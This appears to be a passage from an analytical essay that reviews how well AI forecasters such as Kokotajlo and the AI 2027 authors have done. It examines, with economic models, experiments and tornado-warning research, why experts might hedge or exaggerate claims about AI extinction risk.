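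OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay. Astral Codex Ten implies that the company had noticed how good the essay was, though it may have had other reasons for hiring him. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's introduction cites "previous forecasting successes" as one of its sources. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. The hiring and Vance's statement are evidence of influence, but this influence followed a successful forecast.

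*AI 2027* has been less accurate about timing. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would happen 28 to 44 months after publication, from about August 2027 to December 2028. This is a rough calculation, because progress could speed up or slow down.

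Authors who grade their own predictions also have to choose which version of the forecast to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo report two figures for one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 104% of the predicted pace compared with a typical forecast from their model, but only 66% compared with the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a separate project, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April 2026, but only 14 of those were confirmed.

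If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, critics will bring up the title of AI 2027. Its authors can reply that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that there was always more than a 50% chance it would take longer. This would normally sound like an excuse, but they can prove they said it beforehand. Astral Codex Ten mentioned in the launch announcement that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028.

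Kokotajlo has continued to change his dates. In February 2026, his median for fully automated coding was 2029. By late November, he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In that debate, the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, disagreed with him about the speed of progress. Kokotajlo is still invited onto a prominent podcast, and Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, still cites his 2021 essay with respect. These facts suggest that the changes haven't reduced his influence much, but they don't measure the effect.

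### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that debate, had recently reversed his position. He was already prominent, and Triggernometry's *Dwarkesh Patel* mentions that *Time* listed him among the 100 most influential people in AI. In July 2025, he told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. He had spent well over a year arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job would limit its usefulness.

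On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He had changed his mind because of progress in mathematics. AI had become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and he thought much of AI research consisted of such problems. He therefore thought AI could speed up its own development before it was good at most other jobs.

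Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomed the new forecasts from Patel and others but thought many had come months late. Mowshowitz largely excused the forecasters for this: "Past predictive failures are not what is important." Patel answered his critics in a video on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One critic asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Another said he had ignored how hard it is to define good measures of progress. Both objected to his new argument rather than to his having changed his view.

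Patel doesn't seem to have lost influence by changing his mind, but this is an impression from a few weeks of reactions, and he chose which objections to answer. His change was also easy for an audience to accept. His old forecast hadn't failed, because a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 is compatible with getting it in 2030, and he moved towards the view of many of the people he interviews. Audiences might react much less favorably to someone who moved away from their view, as Zitron would if he decided that AI was improving quickly.

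### From capabilities to politics

Kokotajlo's reputation rests mainly on predicting what AI would be able to do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that such a record is a poor guide to who will be right about the next few years. People like Kokotajlo did well by taking steady trends in computing power and test scores seriously, even when the trends pointed to outcomes that sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks the future of AI will increasingly depend on things like elections, public anger over lost jobs, and relations between the United States and China, which no one can predict from such trends.

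In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. But he also expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological zones. He has since said that he basically got propaganda wrong and was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views. *AI 2027* describes China merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

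Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, may show the same pattern. A commenter on *How did Leo do* (2026), a review of the essay, thought his specific predictions had done well, except perhaps for the race with China that was central to his argument. The reviewer left most of the analysis to Claude, which is made by one of the companies whose growth the essay was about. This probably matters less than the first version's thin coverage of China, which the reviewer later corrected.

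Nardo also points out that Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay largely over a weekend and committed to one specific future, whereas *AI 2027* took a team many months and gave wide ranges of dates. Nardo thinks the forecasts became vaguer because politics now matters more. Another possible reason is that forecasters with a reputation to lose are more careful to state their uncertainty. The pattern also has exceptions, such as dealings between the US military and AI companies, which were running ahead of the scenario according to the *AI 2027* tracker.

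Predictions about society aren't always harder, either. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now. Societies often change slowly, so someone who predicts no change will usually do well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. Superforecasters were too cautious about the maths Olympiad, but similar caution might therefore work better on questions about jobs or laws, at least until AI starts to change those quickly too.

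## Incentives to hedge or overclaim about AI risk

Nobody can yet check a claim that AI will kill everyone, or that it never could, the way they can check a forecast of an AI system's test scores within a year or two. The people who make these claims still care about their reputations, and economists have studied how that concern can distort what experts say.

### Why experts might not say what they believe

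Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who only wants to look well informed. ("Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that take no money or effort to make.) The expert sees private evidence and makes a statement. The audience later compares the statement with what happened to judge how good the expert's information was. They prove that complete honesty almost never lasts in this situation, even though good information usually leads to correct forecasts, because an expert whom the audience expects to be honest can usually gain by slightly misrepresenting the evidence.

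Suppose everyone gives a disaster a 20% chance, and a forecaster's private evidence points the right way 75% of the time. This time it points to a disaster. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should now put the chance at:

0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 43%

Other people would badly want to know about a 43% chance of disaster. But the disaster probably won't happen, so a forecaster who cares only about looking good would do better to claim the evidence was reassuring. Announcing "43%" wouldn't remove this incentive to misreport, because it would reveal that the evidence had pointed to the less likely outcome, and such evidence is more often wrong than right. With evidence of this quality, honest reporting helps the forecaster look good only if the chance everyone assigned beforehand was between 25% and 75%.

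When the forecast can be any number, experts in the model's main examples move it towards what everyone expects, because an extreme forecast suggests bad information. But experts gain by exaggerating if they know how good they are and the audience takes a forecast as their considered judgement. People with better information have more reason to depart from the consensus, so departing from it makes an expert look better informed.

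Contests also encourage exaggeration. Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2018) describes a model in which the most accurate of many forecasters wins a prize and splits it with anyone who ties. Fewer people make unusual forecasts than common ones, so a forecaster who is right about a surprise splits the prize with fewer rivals. Competition alone doesn't have this effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who care about how they compare with rivals behave just as they would alone, as long as their evidence is independent and the winner doesn't take everything.

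Real careers only partly fit these models. In Prendergast and Stole's model, as Valsecchi summarises it, experts exaggerate at first to look talented and later resist changing their minds. But young stock analysts tended to stay close to the crowd, and the economists in Lamont's survey became more extreme with age. Whether experts hedge or exaggerate depends on how their particular audience rewards them, and nobody has measured that for people who talk about AI risk.

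A sensible audience will eventually learn to discount what experts say. According to Valsecchi, in one version of the model the expert can then convey which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. If listeners assume that everyone who warns about AI is exaggerating, they can't tell someone who is terrified from someone who is slightly worried.

### An experiment with coloured balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory on 94 people, who played either forecasters or evaluators. Each round used a ball with a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The ball came from either a good urn or a bad urn, and neither player knew which. The shell always matched the core in the good urn but was unrelated to it in the bad urn. The forecaster saw the shell and reported a colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the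 chance that the ball had come from the good urn. The forecaster earned more when this estimate was higher.

Blue cores made up six in ten in one condition and eight in ten in the other. Forecasters who saw a blue shell had to report it, but those who saw an orange shell could lie and say it was blue. These are the evaluators' average estimates, in percent.

| Forecaster's report | If the core matched | If it did not |
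|---|---|---|
| Blue, when six in ten cores were blue | 54 | 35 |
| Orange, when six in ten cores were blue | 59 | 15 |
| Blue, when eight in ten cores were blue | 56 | 30 |
| Orange, when eight in ten cores were blue | 59 | 17 |

Forecasters who reported the unlikely colour, orange, earned only 2 to 4 extra points when they were right but lost an extra 13 to 20 when they were wrong. Evaluators had good reason to be harsh, because a mistaken orange report could only come from the bad urn, while someone who wrongly said blue might have had good information and lied about it.

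When eight in ten cores were blue, a forecaster who saw an orange shell could expect a rating of about 45 for saying blue and 35 for truthfully saying orange. When six in ten were blue, the expected rating was slightly higher for the truth, at 44, than for saying blue, at 42. Forecasters planned to be honest 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second, so they responded to the incentive as the theory predicts. But they still planned to lie about half the time when honesty had the higher expected rating.

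Distrust may explain some of this, because forecasters have less reason to tell the truth to an audience that already suspects them of lying. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that believed every report, the honesty rate in the less predictable condition rose to about two-thirds.

The experiment is a good test of whether people hide unusual evidence, but a poor one of whether they exaggerate, because forecasters couldn't say how sure they were. It also shows why it's risky to infer motives from incentives, since about 30% of the forecasters mostly told the truth in both conditions, even though lying clearly paid better in one.

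### The rewards for a bold claim

A made-up example shows how rewards might differ between types of claims about AI. Suppose a speaker gives an event a 20% chance of happening by a certain date. Getting attention earns 2 points, being right adds 10, and being wrong subtracts 3. A hedged statement earns 1 point whatever happens. A bold claim without a date earns the 2 points for attention, but nobody grades it.

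| Statement | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and dated, about an ordinary event | 2 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 | 1.6 |
| Bold and dated, about a disaster that leaves nobody to give credit | 2 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.8 × 3 | −0.4 |
| Bold and undated | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged | 1 | 1 |

The speaker thinks the event will probably not happen, but does better by boldly predicting it than by hedging, and better still by predicting it without a date. For an ordinary event, hedging beats the dated prediction only if the penalty for being wrong is above 3.75 points.

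The best choice also depends on how likely the speaker thinks the prediction is to come true. With the original penalty, a dated claim about an ordinary event beats hedging if the speaker thinks it at least 16% likely, and beats an undated claim at 24% or more. A dated prediction of human extinction beats hedging only if the speaker is more than two-thirds sure, and it can never beat an undated one.

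Confident dismissals of extinction risk are also protected from the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a dismissal attracts just as much attention, and nobody gets credit for predicting that nothing will happen. Someone who says an ordinary event won't happen by the date can expect 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points. Someone who says AI won't kill everyone can expect the full 2 points, however likely extinction is, because if they were wrong, nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

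The result depends on the numbers chosen, and the example leaves out the most important reasons for speaking honestly, such as wanting to prevent a disaster or not wanting to frighten people needlessly. But it shows that the same speaker with the same beliefs could have a reason to hedge one claim and overstate another.

### Warnings and dismissals as forecasts

The best-known bold warning is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone on Earth. They are very confident about this but don't say when it will happen. They defend this by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing or the path to it. For example, anyone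 can predict that an ice cube will melt in warm water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

That's a reasonable defence of leaving out the date, though it doesn't show that extinction is as predictable as melting ice. The forecast is also falsifiable in principle, because it would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived. Yudkowsky and Soares would find that error hard to deny, given their title. But until someone builds one, uneventful years won't count against them, and if they are right, nobody will be alive to give them credit.

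*AI 2027* is easier to grade because readers can check much of it long before the outcome it describes. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, but the scenario also describes what should happen to AI companies, computing power and AI research in the years before. If those earlier predictions proved accurate, the scenario would be more credible, but they wouldn't show that AI will wipe out humanity.

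Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Neither gave a date. A smaller disaster, in which an AI deliberately killed many people, would badly embarrass both. But they can cite each year without one as support, even though Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect such years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

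Self-interest could explain all these statements, but so could sincere belief, and a speaker's incentives alone don't show which explanation is right. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Yudkowsky and Soares work for an organisation whose donors worry about AI. Some critics say that AI executives warn about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Yudkowsky, however, was warning about AI long before doing so brought him a large audience.

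Other people give probabilities. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

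### Are these probabilities worth anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI extinction risk. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar events have happened, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think that putting a number on a guess makes it look far more scientific than it is.

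People normally test forecasters' judgement by scoring their forecasts, but this hardly works for rare events. Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody will be left to score them. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the expert who said 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0009 on that question, and the superforecaster who said 0.38% will have about 0.00001. The estimates differ by a factor of eight, but one ordinary mistake on another question would far outweigh the difference in scores.

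How researchers ask the question can also change the answer enormously. In one Forecasting Research Institute survey, members of the public who answered in percentages put the risk of extinction at several percent. Others, who first saw the odds of some familiar rare events, put it at less than one in a million. This is good evidence that the public's estimates mean little. Specialists who have thought about the question for years may answer more consistently, but their answers could still be wrong.

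Defenders of these estimates reply that nobody can avoid making one, because a government that spends nothing on preventing an AI disaster is acting as if the chance is tiny, even if no official writes down a number. Alexander argued in 2024 that a number is a clearer way to state a belief than a word like "unlikely". Others point out that even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be alarming. With about eight billion people alive, that means 30 million expected deaths.

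The last reply is weaker than it looks because 0.38% is one of the disputed numbers. If people can't judge small probabilities, the true figure could be a thousand times lower, or many times higher. The reply about clarity is stronger, but it only shows that numbers help people explain what they think. An official could use numbers that way and still refuse to treat 5% as a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts against confident dismissals. Someone who says there is no risk is giving an estimate close to zero, and has no more past cases or tested theory to base it on than someone who says 10%.

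### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

People who worry about AI often fear that a failed warning will make the public ignore the next one. US tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about 75% are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with local records. In the average respondent's county, almost nine in ten tornado warnings had been false. But people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves after a warning. They also had little idea how often the warnings were wrong, and overestimated their accuracy.

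Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, reached a different conclusion about behaviour. They interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted on it. Like Lim and colleagues, they found no link between the actual share of false alarms and the share people perceived. The result is puzzling because people could hardly have been reacting to a number they didn't know. Perhaps people in the counties with more false alarms picked up habits from neighbours, or differed in some other way the researchers didn't measure.

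Lim and colleagues also review research by the economists Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after adjusting for storm strength and how much notice people had. This doesn't show what the victims thought of the warnings.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt icy roads. For one group, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms. For another, 38 of 56 were. The second group followed and trusted the advice less, but the effect was moderate. According to Lim and colleagues, reducing the share of false alarms below the usual level didn't significantly increase compliance.

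Failing to warn can damage trust too. In a survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), people trusted the National Weather Service less if they thought it had missed tornadoes or issued false alarms. Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. The service has reduced false alarms since 2012, but it now detects a smaller share of tornadoes in advance and gives people less notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* raises the question of whether having fewer false alarms might still save lives. That would depend on how much more seriously people take the remaining warnings.

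### Warnings with a probability attached

The wording of a warning also affects how much damage a false alarm does. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. The chance of the loss varied by round and averaged 50%. One group saw the exact probability, another saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, a third saw both, and a fourth got no forecast.

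When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if the loss was at least 75% likely. Without a forecast, most students took the risk, so a recommendation to buy protection was like a warning to change their decision. These are the shares of students' decisions that followed the best advice.

| Forecast | When paying was best | When taking the risk was best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
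| Recommendation only | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Students were much more likely to act on a warning when they saw the probability. Recommendations alone worked slightly better when the advice was to carry on as usual. As false alarms accumulated, students became less willing to follow later warnings, especially if they saw only recommendations. The recommendations were always correct given the odds, so students were discounting good advice because of bad luck. A second study found little evidence that explaining how the researchers had calculated the advice could replace showing the probability.

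This is encouraging for people who want to warn about AI without claiming to be certain. But the students saw 100 results, and losses were likely when they were warned. A speaker who gives extinction a 5% chance is asking people to act on something that probably won't happen, with no series of past warnings to judge this one by.

False alarms about AI could also hurt people who didn't raise them. Unlike tornado warnings, which come from one agency, AI warnings come from many unconnected people, and the public may not distinguish between those people. In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it was worried about misuse. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of AI warnings still bring this up. OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, so this wasn't a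 failed forecast, but people who remember a warning and no disaster may treat it as one.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A prediction of disaster can also turn out wrong because people acted on it, as defenders of the worst-case Covid projections argued. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would malfunction when 2000 arrived. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people think the repairs prevented a disaster, while others point out that several countries spent much less and also had few problems. That comparison is imperfect, since those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere, but it offers some evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no such comparison is possible for superintelligence, because a superintelligence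 built anywhere would kill people everywhere.

Experts may gain from giving advice that prevents others from testing whether it was right. Camara (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, gives the example of a critic who privately likes a film by an unknown director. If the critic recommends the film, many people will see it and can judge the recommendation, but if the critic pans it, few will find out whether the review was fair. In Camara's model, a stronger reputation can make this problem worse, because more people follow the advice and so fewer learn whether it was right. Competition between experts or customer reviews can help by giving the audience other sources of information.

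Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. If governments did so, nobody would find out whether it would have killed everyone. But anyone who sincerely believed their argument would recommend the same thing, so the recommendation is not evidence of bad faith.

People who promise great things from AI can also benefit when their advice is never tested. In *When Second Opinions Hurt*, Liu and Sanyal (2011) model a decision-maker who may cancel a reform after receiving bad news, so that nobody can tell whether it would have worked. This possibility encourages less well-informed experts to recommend the reform more often. An executive who predicts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years could similarly blame regulators if it doesn't.

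### Changing the incentives

Speakers can make their claims easier to test by adding dated predictions about what should happen before any disaster. In the points example, this replaces a claim worth −0.4 with one worth 1.6, because people will be around to give credit. For example, the accurate predictions about AI progress in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay helped give him an audience for his warnings. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between its tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So an intermediate prediction is most useful when the speaker's opponents would expect it to fail. "AI will get better at maths" is now a poor choice, because nearly everyone expects it.

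Stating a probability has the best experimental support. Bolton and Katok's students followed warnings more readily when the warnings included a probability, and in the vaccine experiment an official who gave a range lost less trust after bad news than one who sounded certain. Whether a public speaker benefits depends on how much attention they lose by giving a number. Suppose saying "20%" instead of "this will happen" halves the attention from 2 points to 1 and cuts the penalty for a miss from 3 points to 1. The claim is then worth 1 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 points, a little more than the undated claim. If the audience also gives only half as much credit for a correct call, the value falls to 1.2, and the speaker would do better to sound certain and leave out the date.

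Bets give speakers a financial reason to be careful, and Caplan thinks that losing one made Ehrlich's later claims more measured. An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because anyone who bets on it can't collect if they win. Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in 2017 by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 immediately, with Yudkowsky agreeing to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet reveals little about Yudkowsky's beliefs, since it's also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely might accept those terms just to make a point. Larger bets on intermediate events would be more informative, but speakers can refuse them, as Musk has done with Marcus's offers.

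Publishing wrong forecasts holds forecasters accountable only if audiences look at them. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that people penalized confident advisers they knew to be inaccurate. When information about accuracy was missing or cost something to get, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People also made less effort to check confident advisers' accuracy. A list of wrong forecasts on a forecaster's own website may therefore never reach the people who most need it.

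In *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari, one of the researchers behind the coloured-ball experiment, told Todesco that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate they turn out to be instead of by the advice itself. An interviewer could do this by reading out a guest's earlier dated predictions before asking for new ones. That would help with claims about what AI will be able to do by next year. For claims about extinction, the interviewer could ask what earlier signs the guest expects to see, and by when.
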